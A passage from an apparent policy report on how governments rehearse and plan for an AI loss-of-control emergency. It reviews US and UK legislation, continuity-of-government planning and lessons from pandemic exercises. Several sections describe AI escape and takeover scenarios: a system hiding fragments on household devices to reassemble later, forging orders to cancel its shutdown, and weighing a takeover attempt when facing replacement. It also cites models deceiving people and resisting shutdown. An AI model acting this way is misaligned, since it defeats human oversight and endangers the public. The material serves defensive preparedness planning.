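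A broad definition suits a testing programme, which needs to record small failures in order to estimate the chance of large ones. It would be useless as a trigger for an emergency response, because officials would receive reports all day. The bill also tells the Department of Energy to use the test results to develop recommended containment protocols and "contingency planning". This could give planners measured evidence, which they now lack, of how often particular models try to evade control. However, the bill gives FEMA no role and does not require anyone to rehearse the plans. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still with the Senate commerce committee in mid-2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page on the legislation-tracking website PolicySoup.

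In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026*. It would require CISA to update the plans for all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and hospitals. The deadline is a year in the bill's text but nine months in the senator's announcement. CISA would then have to revise every plan at least once every two years and send each new version to Congress.

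The think tanks' proposals lacked a fixed schedule, but requiring one has not been enough to keep sector plans current. A 2024 presidential memorandum already required updates every two years, yet the plans for some sectors are more than ten years old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Sending Congress copies of the plans would at least make a missed update visible.

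Warner's bill deals mainly with malicious uses of AI. The plans would cover attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure operators use, attacks carried out with AI, and deception with fake images, audio or text. An agency could add a section on an AI system that malfunctioned or escaped control, but it would not have to. The agencies would also be starting from incomplete risk assessments. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that none of the AI risk assessments that agencies had prepared for their sectors fully covered the six basic activities of such an assessment. Warner's bill was in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4728* (2026).

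| Law or bill | Does it require an exercise? | Does it cover AI loss of control? | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Katrina Act, 2006 | Yes | Possible, as a catastrophic incident | At least every two years | In force; latest exercise is on cyberattacks |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Yes | Possible, as an emerging technology | Once, within a year of the annex | In force; no public record of the exercise |
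| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No, only contingency planning | Yes, with a broad definition | Yearly update of a plan for federal oversight | In committee, mid-2026 |
| Warner bill, 2026 | No, only updated plans | Not required | Every two years | In committee, July 2026 |

Several other bills were before Congress by the autumn. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) names the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and a proposed permanent ban on superintelligence. A July 2026 House bill would have the National Nuclear Security Administration set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026). The programme might identify dangerous models, but officials would still have to practise responding to them.

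CISA could also host AI exercises. Congress gave the agency its own National Cyber Exercise Program, separate from FEMA's exercise program. The statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Domestic Security*, requires exercises to be based on current risk assessments and, as far as practicable, to simulate the loss of a government or infrastructure network in a cyber incident. An AI agent that broke into a power company would fit that description well, but a ministry's own AI system that staff could no longer overrule would fit it as badly as it fits a cyber plan.

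### The European Union's exercises

In March 2025 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief promised regular EU-wide exercises in the Preparedness Union Strategy. The exercises are meant to bring together the armed forces, civil protection agencies, police, health workers and firefighters. As in Britain, officials could choose AI as a subject without changing the law.

The exercises would need different participants, however. AI developers send their most important incident reports to the AI Office, a regulator that does not normally take part in disaster response. An exercise could begin with a developer's report to that office and measure how long the news took to reach national governments. This would test the link between AI regulation and emergency response, where the Union's rules for developers offer little help. RAND Europe's cabinet exercise was a step in this direction,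 but each country played separately.

### The companies' own rehearsals

AI companies have been rehearsing too. Curi (2026) reported in the October Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cut off financial services, the internet, or power and water. It might begin when a swarm of agents escaped from an internal test or a criminal misused a public model. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company held "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and did not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

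Much of this planning concerns politics. The executives were preparing for public anger and for a Democratic Congress that might try to shut AI down. Curi found that the work focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence whatever laws followed a disaster. It also included testing worst-case scenarios, but Curi gives no detail about practising how to contain a system.

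Containment exercises may well take place elsewhere in the same companies. Anthropic's policy on the risks of more powerful models includes incident readiness exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), but the public cannot tell how demanding these exercises are. OpenAI's handling of its June alert suggests that passing a warning on internally deserves as much practice as the technical response.

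A company can rehearse finding the fault, stopping the model and telling its chief executive, but it can't find out by itself whether a ministry would respond or which of two agencies would give it instructions. Companies also have a political reason to want joint exercises, because officials who have worked through an AI incident with engineers may be less likely to demand something impossible, such as switching off every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. Governments would need to guard against working too closely with companies, because a company that helps write the scenario could steer it away from its own weaknesses.

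Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. This is an informal sample of unnamed people, and their forecasts are not evidence that an event will happen. The current US national exercise finishes in 2027, and the next is due in 2028. If the insiders were right, the event would come before the US could hold a national exercise on AI, and officials would have to rely on whatever smaller exercises they had held.

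### What governments have disclosed

Few AI exercises with officials are known. They include CISA's two AI cyber exercises in 2024, RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence and RAND Europe's cabinet exercise. Outside organisations have run several more. No government has announced a top-level national exercise mainly about AI loss of control.

The lack of public reports of AI exercises in Britain is only weak evidence that it has not held small ones. In July 2025 Baroness Anderson, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that it does not publish its exercises for terrorism or other emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Emergencies and Terrorism* (2025) lists two exceptions: when an inquiry asks for them, and when publication would make the public better prepared. The Resilience Academy also shares lessons from selected large exercises in a public digest. Ministers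 and officials could therefore have rehearsed an AI escape without the public knowing. A very large AI exercise is unlikely to have gone unreported, because a Tier 1 exercise would involve thousands of people, and the government announced the 2025 pandemic exercise in advance.

The Congressional Research Service can list the scenario of every US national exercise since 2014, but the reports on how they went are not public. Disclosure varies among smaller exercises. CISA did not disclose the scenario for its first AI exercise, which was standard practice for a tabletop, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). But CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) contains findings from a much larger exercise on attacks through badly configured cloud services. Private companies took part in both exercises, so their involvement does not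 rule out publication.

Governments have good reasons to keep some exercise results secret. An attacker could use a detailed report on a failed exercise to decide where to strike. Because developers train AI models on public text, a later model could also learn how officials planned to detect and contain it. Companies would speak less freely if they expected their mistakes to be published.

These reasons apply to the scenario and the weaknesses it exposed, but they are much less convincing as grounds for hiding that an exercise took place. The British government could publish the date, the lead department, the types of organisation that took part, and the number of recommendations still outstanding, while a parliamentary committee read the rest in private. The government's own exception for exercises that help the public prepare would allow it to publish more. If officials rehearsed an AI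 incident that stopped card payments and phone networks for three days, people would benefit from knowing how much cash, water and food the planners had assumed households would have.

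## Keeping government running when AI is the cause

A household that stores cash, water and food relies on a working government to restore supplies within days. Governments therefore make continuity of government plans to keep the state's essential functions running through a catastrophe. They designed most of these plans for wars, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. An AI system that nobody could control would strain the plans in different ways, especially if it were running on the government's own computers.

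### What a continuity plan contains

Planners start with essential functions, the work that cannot stop. For a benefits agency, that means paying people on time but probably not publishing the annual report. They then decide who takes over if the head of the agency is dead or out of reach, and which decisions that person may make. Staff who lose their building need an alternate site with equipment and copies of the records. They also need protected communications, such as phone lines that outsiders can't listen to and that keep working when the public network fails. A successor at an alternate site can do very little if nobody else can confirm that the succession has taken place.

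In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 40, which President Obama issued in July 2016, set the national continuity policy. FEMA does not distribute the directive but publishes its main principles in a guidance circular. The highest priorities are eight national essential functions, including preserving constitutional government, defending the country and stabilising the economy. Each federal agency identifies which of its tasks support these functions, under rules such as FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements*. A companion directive, FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management*, would be a natural place to ask agencies which essential functions they could no longer perform without AI.

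Older American plans relied on having enough warning to move leaders before an attack. Agencies now spread their work across several places, and online, in advance, according to *Federal Continuity Directive and Continuity of Government*, a guide to the newer rules by the consultancy Tidal Basin. That suits an AI emergency, which might give no warning.

The current American policy is hard to determine. An order reproduced in the U.S. Code cites a memorandum called National Continuity Policy, which President Biden issued on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. It may have replaced the 2016 directive. Two months later, President Trump's order on preparedness, the one that called for a national risk register, started a review of continuity policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The revised policies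 were to follow a new National Resilience Strategy, due within 90 days, according to the law-firm article *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. There appears to be no public account of the review's conclusions, though officials may have finished it in secret, since much of this policy is classified.

The order told officials reviewing preparedness policy to "move away from an all-hazards approach", according to the text in the U.S. Code. That could matter for AI, because an all-hazards plan covers an AI emergency even if it doesn't mention AI. If officials planned continuity around listed risks instead, they would have to put AI on the list.

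### Britain's War Books

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Home Defence Programme. Jarvis (2025) told Parliament that the government set it up in August 2024 to prepare for a possible escalation to conflict. Damian Johnson, a Ministry of Defence official, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that the Cabinet Office leads the programme and the National Security Council oversees it.

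A central task is to rewrite the War Books by the end of 2026. *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* (Allison, 2026) describes the original, from before the First World War, as a single volume that set out what each department would do, and in what order, as the country went from peace to war. It later covered requisitioning ships, censoring the press, dispersing the government and calling up reserves. Each department had its own chapter. Officials let the practice lapse after the Cold War and abandoned it altogether in 2004.

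The planners behind the 1939 War Book assumed that people who had never seen it could put it into effect. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who had helped to prepare it, wrote that this "proved to be fallacious". Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, adds that ministers struggled to manage the measures without knowing how one depended on another. A minister ordering a data centre to shut down would likewise need to know which hospitals, banks and ministries relied on it. Mason also doubts that a modern war would begin with a recognisable last few days of peace, because an enemy could start with sabotage and cyberattacks. AI loss of control might have no clear beginning either.

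No public continuity plan or exercise in Britain or the United States appears to name AI loss of control. In its July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office says the new War Books will cover conflict and threats against the UK mainland. The report discusses AI separately, mainly in connection with jobs, cyberattacks and fake news. Langford (2026), in *Britain's biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow*, reports that the exercise planned for 2027 to test the refreshed War Book concerns hybrid attacks. The War Books are secret, so officials could have added an AI chapter without saying so.

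Officials might think they don't need separate arrangements for AI, since the Cabinet Office relies mainly on general capabilities, and dispersing ministers or rationing fuel works much the same way whatever the cause. That is good enough only if the general arrangements would still work in an AI crisis.

### Five assumptions

Continuity plans make assumptions that are reasonable for a flood or a bombing. A severe cyberattack would undermine some of these assumptions, and losing control of an AI system would undermine the others.

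| Assumption | Severe cyberattack | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can trust their communications | Fails | Fails, and the AI system may try to block orders against it |
| The threat is outside government systems | Fails | Fails, and officials may have installed the system themselves |
| Moving people helps | Only if the new site has separate computers | Only if the new site also avoids the same AI model |
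| The emergency ends | Usually holds, after costly repairs | May fail |
| Officials' own AI tools give sound advice | Usually holds, if the data are sound | May fail in many departments at once |

**Communications.** In 2024 Chinese hackers got into several American phone companies, and CISA advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messages, which a phone company cannot read. Encryption doesn't prove who is speaking, though, and criminals already use AI to imitate voices. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off would gain most from forging an order to cancel the shutdown.

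The remedies are old ones, such as using code words, calling back on a separate network, and requiring two people in the same room to confirm an order. The British government is upgrading its Resilient Voice System, a backup telephone network, at 47 sites, and the Cabinet Office expects to add five more by the end of the 2026–27 financial year. The Cabinet Office does not list the sites, so it is unclear whether ministers could use the network to reach an AI developer or a cloud company.

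The armed forces could help by carrying messages in person, because a liaison officer who knows the local police chief by sight is hard to impersonate. By early December 2026 the Ministry of Defence had turned its Standing Joint Command into a Homeland Joint Command with 19,000 personnel, as Allison (2026) reports in *New command takes charge of Britain's homeland defence*. Its commander, Lieutenant General Paul Griffiths, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that eight regional military commands already have liaison officers working with local resilience forums.

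In 2020 American officials discovered that Russian intelligence had used a SolarWinds software update to get into nine federal agencies, so continuity planners already have to allow for an enemy inside the network. Those agencies could look for an intruder, but if the cause were an AI system that a ministry had bought and given access to payments, staff would see only authorised activity in the logs. They might have to shut down the payments to stop the system.

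Moving ministers to a bunker protects them from a bomb but does little against a cyberattack if the bunker's computers connect to the network under attack. The American practice of spreading work online also protects agencies from losing a building, but it makes them depend more on cloud companies, whose machines a government might have to disconnect. An alternate site for an AI emergency would need its own computers, paper copies of the essential records, and staff who had practised working without AI.

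Federal continuity rules in the United States have long required agencies to be able to keep essential functions going from an alternate site for 30 days. After a cyberattack, engineers can usually rebuild from clean copies within weeks or months, and governments can arrest or negotiate with the people responsible. An AI emergency might be harder to end. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI system might return after people contained it. Before containment, it could hide pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a program that would watch the news for signs that the government was relaxing its restrictions and then put the pieces back together. Gruetzemacher calls this an example of what a determined system might do, and no one has seen a system do it.

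Replacing the affected computers and networks would make it almost certain that the AI system was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do so unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Otherwise, emergency arrangements might drag on, with a small group of leaders holding unusual powers. Gruetzemacher considers a recovery that concentrated power inadequate, even if it restored the infrastructure. In wartime Britain, Parliament kept postponing the general election due by 1940, and the country did not vote until 1945. Victory in Europe was an obvious moment to return to normal politics, but an AI emergency might never offer one.

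In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. An official who asks an AI tool to summarise reports about an escaped model could be asking a copy of that model, or one with the same fault. In a cyberattack, the tool might have false data, but it would have no aims of its own. In an AI loss-of-control incident, departments using the same model could all get the same bad advice, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

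If ministers ordered a model withdrawn, they might also switch off tools their own crisis staff were using. Planners could keep a list of which departments depend on which model and decide in advance which tools to turn off at the first warning. An exercise could have a tool give a slightly wrong summary halfway through, so that evaluators can see whether anyone checks it against the original reports.

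### Why food and medicine belong in the plan

Containing an AI system could itself do great harm. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system needs in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The most drastic containment measures would cut off power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. A leader who expected that would hesitate, perhaps for too long. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that governments should make society better able to survive a shutdown, so that leaders will be willing to order one when they have to.

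Preparing for a shutdown can justify ordering one on weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down Britain's data networks for a week would cost £60 billion and that an uncontained AI system would cost £300 billion. If the shutdown were sure to work, a minister who looked only at expected cost would order it once the chance that the threat was real passed 20 percent. If food stocks, backup power and paper procedures halved the cost of the shutdown, the minister would act at 10 percent. That could save days of waiting for better evidence, but it would also mean more false alarms, because at exactly 10 percent the threat would turn out not to be real nine times out of ten.

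Gruetzemacher applies similar reasoning to the choice of measures, suggesting that each class should become available only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would do. Reducing the damage a shutdown would do therefore allows a government to justify one in a less serious incident.

However, the claim that leaders will act only if society can bear the damage is too strong. In March 2020 British ministers ordered a lockdown whose cost nobody could estimate, only three days after announcing a scheme to pay furloughed workers' wages. But people were already dying, and ministers could see what would happen if they waited. In an AI emergency they might have to act on a developer's warning before anyone had been hurt, which would make heavy and certain damage much harder to accept.

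Britain is poorly prepared for a network shutdown. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that the country imports 80 percent of the active ingredient for penicillin from China and lost its last antibiotic factory in 2025. Nine retailers account for about 94.5 percent of the food sold through supermarkets. If the government cut the networks and these retailers' ordering systems failed, most households would feel the effects within days. The committee also found that plans tend to cover one crisis at a time, whereas a shutdown would disrupt phones, payments, deliveries and hospitals together.

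The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) reports that a committee wants strategic reserves of medicines, food and farm supplies. The committee was responding to wars and fragile supply chains, but the reserves would be just as useful in an AI shutdown. Britain and its NATO allies agreed in 2016 on seven requirements for civilian resilience, which cover continuity of government as well as energy, food and water, communications and transport.

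Gruetzemacher suggests that food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no government has acted on their work. Medicine and power need attention too, and a country that heats its homes with gas would be especially vulnerable in winter. Gruetzemacher also proposes measures to keep a shutdown possible, such as fitting power stations with a physical off switch that nobody can bypass over a network and requiring two people on site to restart them.

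Gruetzemacher raises the possibility of a protocol under which infrastructure would shut down by default if its operators received no instructions from government leaders. This would guard against an AI system that cut the government off from the people running the power stations. But storms cut communications too, and a power station that shut down whenever it lost contact would make an ordinary disaster much worse. Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic triggers are generally a poor fit for the most extreme measures. A safer plan would extend the line of succession to the control room, where a named engineer would have authority to act and would have rehearsed when to use it.

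### Whether resilience would deter an AI system

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could deter an AI system from trying to take control. A takeover would be harder to plan against a society that could survive a shutdown, and riskier for the system if it believed leaders would order one. The Home Defence Programme is based partly on the same idea about hostile states. Johnson told the Lords committee that its aims include deterring crisis and conflict.

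This reasoning holds for a system that has something to lose from a failed takeover. Suppose that an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, carrying on under human control at 20 and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. With these invented numbers, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20 percent, so resilience that cut the chance from 30 percent to 10 percent would deter the system. But if the developer is about to replace the system with a newer model, it can't carry on anyway, so it has nothing to lose and any chance of success is worth taking. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system in that position might take significant risks. AI companies replace their models every few months, so this exception could cover many cases.

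Deterrence also requires the system to know about the preparations and find them credible. Governments would have to publish enough for a model to learn that a shutdown was a serious possibility, without revealing details that would help it evade one. Even then, a deterred system might wait. If people came to depend on it more in the meantime, a shutdown would do more harm and the threat would become less credible.

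There is little evidence for the claim. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI models deceived people or resisted being shut down, but these show only that models sometimes act against their overseers, not that a model would hold back because a country had stockpiled food. Researchers could test a version of the idea by giving models simulated chances to escape, varying what the models read about the government's preparations, and counting the attempts. Models may behave differently in tests, so a good result would be only weak reassurance.

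Planners don't need the deterrence claim to justify the spending. Antibiotic stocks and backup power would be useful in a war or a pandemic, and they would make it easier to shut down an AI system whether or not the risk of shutdown had affected its behavior.

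## Whether exercises lead to better preparation

Exercises help only if people learn from them and then change something, and every proposal for AI crisis exercises assumes that they will. The COVID-19 pandemic tested that assumption, because Britain and the United States had each held a large pandemic exercise within the previous four years. Both exercises exposed serious weaknesses, many of which remained when the virus arrived.

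### Exercise Cygnus

British officials began planning Exercise Cygnus in 2014, postponed it because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and held it on 18–20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight local resilience forums. Most worked from their usual offices by phone and email, while ministers and officials attended four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, describes a scenario in which the country was in the seventh week of its response to an influenza pandemic. Up to half the population would be affected, and 200,000 to 400,000 people could die. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived.

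Public Health England, the agency that ran the exercise, concluded that the command arrangements were sound but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons. Some organisations arrived without plans, or with plans so new that staff had not trained to use them. The national strategy referred to plans and organisations that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care services could support those patients. Participants also made decisions about mass burials without considering how the public might react.

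*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the follow-up to the exercise. In February 2017 a ministerial subcommittee discussed pandemic planning without mentioning the exercise's central conclusion. It set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the follow-up work by early 2018, and never met again. That August a senior official warned that the health department had not assigned enough people to the programme. The deadline slipped by a year, and the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its contingency planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, 44 months after the exercise, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Scotland did better, with eight incomplete when the pandemic struck.

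In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each one, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the day's proceedings, *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) similarly said that officials had "taken forward" actions on all of them. These statements are compatible with Hallett's count, because a department can act on a recommendation for years without finishing it. Anyone checking on an AI exercise would need to ask how many corrections were complete.

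The follow-up did produce a draft pandemic influenza bill, which the government quickly adapted into emergency legislation for COVID-19 in March 2020. A draft bill takes a few lawyers some months to write, and the government can then keep it until it is needed. Extra capacity in social care would have required money and staff every year, and that work remained unfinished.

Three exercises over 13 years, the last of them Cygnus, found much the same problem in social care. In 2003 an exercise on SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus, identified the need for a care homes strategy. A Welsh exercise in 2014 found that the capacity of adult care was the most significant weakness. Ford (2026), in *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*, reported that in October 2026 the inquiry found that poor local government planning had contributed to the pandemic's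 devastating effect on adult social care.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of pandemic influenza exercises, between January and August 2019. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar came before a four-day functional exercise in August, which involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of influenza in China and carried it home. The August exercise picked up the scenario 47 days after doctors identified the first US case. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

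HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that federal plans made HHS the lead agency, but that HHS had no mechanism for assigning work to other departments and too little money to pay them. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new strain appeared. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and foreign suppliers would not be able to make up the shortage. HHS and FEMA both sent briefings for senior leaders to the White House, and people were unsure which was official. States did not know which channels to use to request information from federal agencies or report to them, and they had trouble requesting supplies because there was no standard, well-understood process.

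Participants were also unsure whether the president could declare an emergency for a natural disease outbreak under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. President Trump did so for COVID-19 in March 2020. Participants had identified the right question, but officials settled it during the emergency. An AI exercise could alert government lawyers early to a similar question, such as whether a network shutdown ordered to contain an AI system would qualify for disaster relief.

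HHS had much less time to act than the British government. It issued the final report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. Officials could have decided within five months which department would brief the White House, though no government could have built a domestic mask industry in that time.

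The exercise may have helped some participants by introducing them to the problem in advance. According to Government Technology, dozens of staff from Connecticut's public health department took part, and many of them went on to lead the state's response to COVID-19. This does not show that Connecticut responded better than states that did not take part.

### Acting on the lessons

Hallett concluded that exercises were worth their cost and ministers' time, but that governments had to hold them regularly and act on the results. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for the four UK governments to hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years. After any civil emergency exercise, they should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, naming who will take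 each step, unless national security prevents it. Hallett also wanted critics from outside government to challenge the plans, and a new independent body, set up by law, to assess the country's preparedness.

The UK government accepted part of this. The 2025 pandemic exercise, called Pegasus, followed the recommendation, and officials drew up a programme of one top-level exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. The government also committed to publishing the findings of top-level exercises unless there was a good reason not to, but said this could take up to 12 months. It declined to create the statutory body and chose expert panels chaired by outsiders instead.

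Whether a report takes three months or 12 matters more for AI than for influenza. At the pace the AI Security Institute has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow to about one and a half times its current level in three months and more than five times in a year. A report that took a year would describe how officials coped with models that companies had already replaced. The commitment also covers only top-level exercises, so it would exclude the smaller ones in which officials are most likely to rehearse an AI incident.

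American auditors had been asking for better follow-up for years. In September 2012 the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2012) told FEMA to manage, track and validate corrections from exercises and real disasters. In a report reissued in December 2015, GAO recommended that FEMA regularly report on the status of corrections from earlier national exercises. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that FEMA still had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions and had completed after-action reviews for only 29 percent of disasters between 2017 and 2019.

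FEMA then changed its procedures. In January 2022 it issued guidance on which reviews to complete first, how long they should take and when to share them outside the agency. In June 2022 it launched the Issue Resolution System, a database for recording problems and tracking the work to fix them. GAO has closed its recommendations as implemented, but noted that the database will help only if staff use it fully. FEMA officials described the database as the record for major declared disasters, and an AI emergency might never be declared one. It is unclear whether findings from exercises also go into it.

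The Congressional Research Service also notes that other departments run large exercises of their own, and that nothing requires them to coordinate these with FEMA's national exercise or combine the results. Crimson Contagion, for example, was run outside FEMA's programme. An AI exercise led by CISA or the Department of Energy could produce good findings that FEMA's planners never use.

### Measuring the effect of an exercise

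Researchers often ask participants after an emergency exercise whether they feel more confident or understand the plan better. These answers are easy to collect, but people can feel confident in a plan that will fail. HHS used a more demanding method in its Crimson Contagion exercise, where evaluators kept logs and compared participants' decisions with the written plans. This method can find gaps in a plan, but it cannot show whether an exercise improves the response to a real emergency.

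A better test would compare organisations that had exercised with similar ones that had not, during the same emergency. COVID-19 made such a comparison possible, because eight of 42 local resilience forums had taken part in Cygnus and 12 of the 50 American states in Crimson Contagion. Researchers could compare how quickly participants and non-participants distributed protective equipment or opened extra hospital beds. The groups are small, though, and the participants may already have been better prepared. Six of the eight British forums had exercised their influenza plans since 2014, so if the eight did better than the other forums, that would not prove Cygnus was the reason.

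Hallett's conclusion that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had carried out the lessons rests on a different kind of evidence, drawn from more than 200 witness statements and the questioning of 68 witnesses. The inquiry could use this evidence to follow individual recommendations and find where work had stopped, so it is good evidence about why nothing changed. It is much harder to estimate how many lives the changes would have saved, because that depends on decisions that ministers never faced.

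Cygnus also led most of the forums to revise and practise their plans in the months beforehand, because they knew the date. Publishing the date of an AI exercise might similarly lead a ministry to find out which AI models it depends on, even if the exercise itself went badly.

Governments may learn more from real emergencies than from exercises. Taiwan used its experience of SARS to expand testing quickly in 2020, while Britain had only one confirmed SARS infection. But governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Hallett found that the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 had given Britain a false sense of security. The AI incidents of summer 2026, which did limited harm, could have the same effect on officials.

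### Four objections

The sociologist Lee Clarke made the best-known argument against planning for unprecedented disasters in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and protecting civilians in a nuclear war, all written by organisations with little relevant experience. Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" and argued that they served mainly to persuade the public, and sometimes the organisations themselves, that somebody was in control. An AI emergency plan could easily become a fantasy document, because nobody has yet contained a powerful AI system that was resisting.

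Supporters can reply that an exercise is a good way to expose a fantasy document. Cygnus supports them, since Public Health England tested the plans and reported that they were inadequate. But their reply does not cover the follow-up, which is where the reassurance came from. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the readiness board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". Planners could make an AI exercise better at exposing weak plans by letting the players fail. If the containment order comes too late, the scenario should continue with the AI system still running.

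A second worry is that rehearsing one scenario narrows people's thinking. Britain had prepared for influenza when the coronavirus pandemic began. Its officials had never practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns in exercises, and Hallett found that they rarely asked "what if" questions. Yet they had rehearsed outbreaks of MERS, which a coronavirus also causes, in 2016 and 2018. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined the findings of the 2016 MERS exercise with those from Cygnus to ask how to stop a new disease from spreading.

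The starting point narrowed the exercises too. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the response and Crimson Contagion on the 47th day after the first American case, so participants could practise coping with a pandemic but had little opportunity to practise stopping one. The AI equivalent would be an exercise that began with a model already running on thousands of computers. Varying the scenario answers the objection only if planners also vary the starting point, so that some exercises open with an ambiguous alert that may turn out to be a false alarm. The draft influenza bill shows that work on the wrong scenario can still be useful, although the plans for controlling the disease did not carry over as the legal powers did.

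Critics can also argue that AI loss of control is too speculative to take officials' time away from floods and pandemics. Planning for one risk can take staff from another. Follow-up work on pandemic influenza lost staff to Brexit planning, even though influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register. An AI exercise that produced 22 lessons would need some of the same people to act on them.

The best reply is that an AI exercise can be small. A one-day tabletop exercise for 30 people would take 30 working days, whereas Cygnus would have taken about 2,850, not counting preparation, if everyone had taken part for all three days. The incidents of summer 2026 are enough evidence to justify spending 30 days, and some of the corrections, such as a monitored phone number for developers, are cheap. This argument does not justify a national exercise on the scale of Pegasus.

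The last objection is that an AI company could steer the conclusions as well as the scenario, for example towards weaker regulation, though officials need the companies' engineers. Public bodies have interests too, and the two pandemic exercises offer mixed evidence on how far these affect the findings. Public Health England took part in Cygnus and wrote the report, which was nevertheless blunt. HHS evaluated an exercise in which it was the lead agency and concluded that it needed more authority and money, which may well have been correct but also suited the agency.

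Outside assessors would help if they design the scenario, can see the companies' records and write the findings. The companies could correct factual errors, and the assessors could publish a list of the corrections. Outside assessors would help more with conclusions about government than with technical ones. If only the developer's engineers can say whether a shutdown command would have worked, the assessors will have to run the command in a test or report that they could not check the engineers' answer.

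### What an exercise requirement should contain

A government could write most of these safeguards into a short rule. The table's deadlines for reports and action plans come from the inquiry's recommendations. The other provisions are suggestions based on what went wrong in the two pandemic exercises.

| Provision | Possible rule for AI exercises | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied scenarios | Change the cause and the starting point each time | Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both began about seven weeks in |
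| Wide participation | Include developers, cloud companies and local responders | Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus |
| Outside assessors | People independent of government and the companies set the scenario and write the findings | Public Health England and HHS assessed exercises in which they took part |
| Published lessons | A summary within three months, with sensitive details going to a parliamentary committee | The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after legal proceedings |
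| Deadlines for correction | An action plan within six months, with an owner, a date and a budget for each correction | 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were incomplete after 44 months |
| Retesting | The next exercise repeats the tasks that failed | Exercises in 2003, 2014 and 2016 all found weaknesses in social care |

The budget matters most for corrections that need permanent staff. Hallett's account suggests that a deadline alone would not have saved the work on social care, because officials were already two years behind schedule when the pandemic began. If a department cannot pay for a correction, its minister could be required to tell Parliament and publicly accept the risk. Ministers would then find it harder to claim they had acted on a recommendation they had dropped.

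### Telling a programme from a single event

In mid-2017, the follow-up to Cygnus would have looked like a serious programme to an outsider. It had a board chaired by two departments, a written work plan, a deadline and a route for reporting to ministers. An outsider would have found its weaknesses only by asking more specific questions, such as when the ministers had last met and how many lessons were complete.

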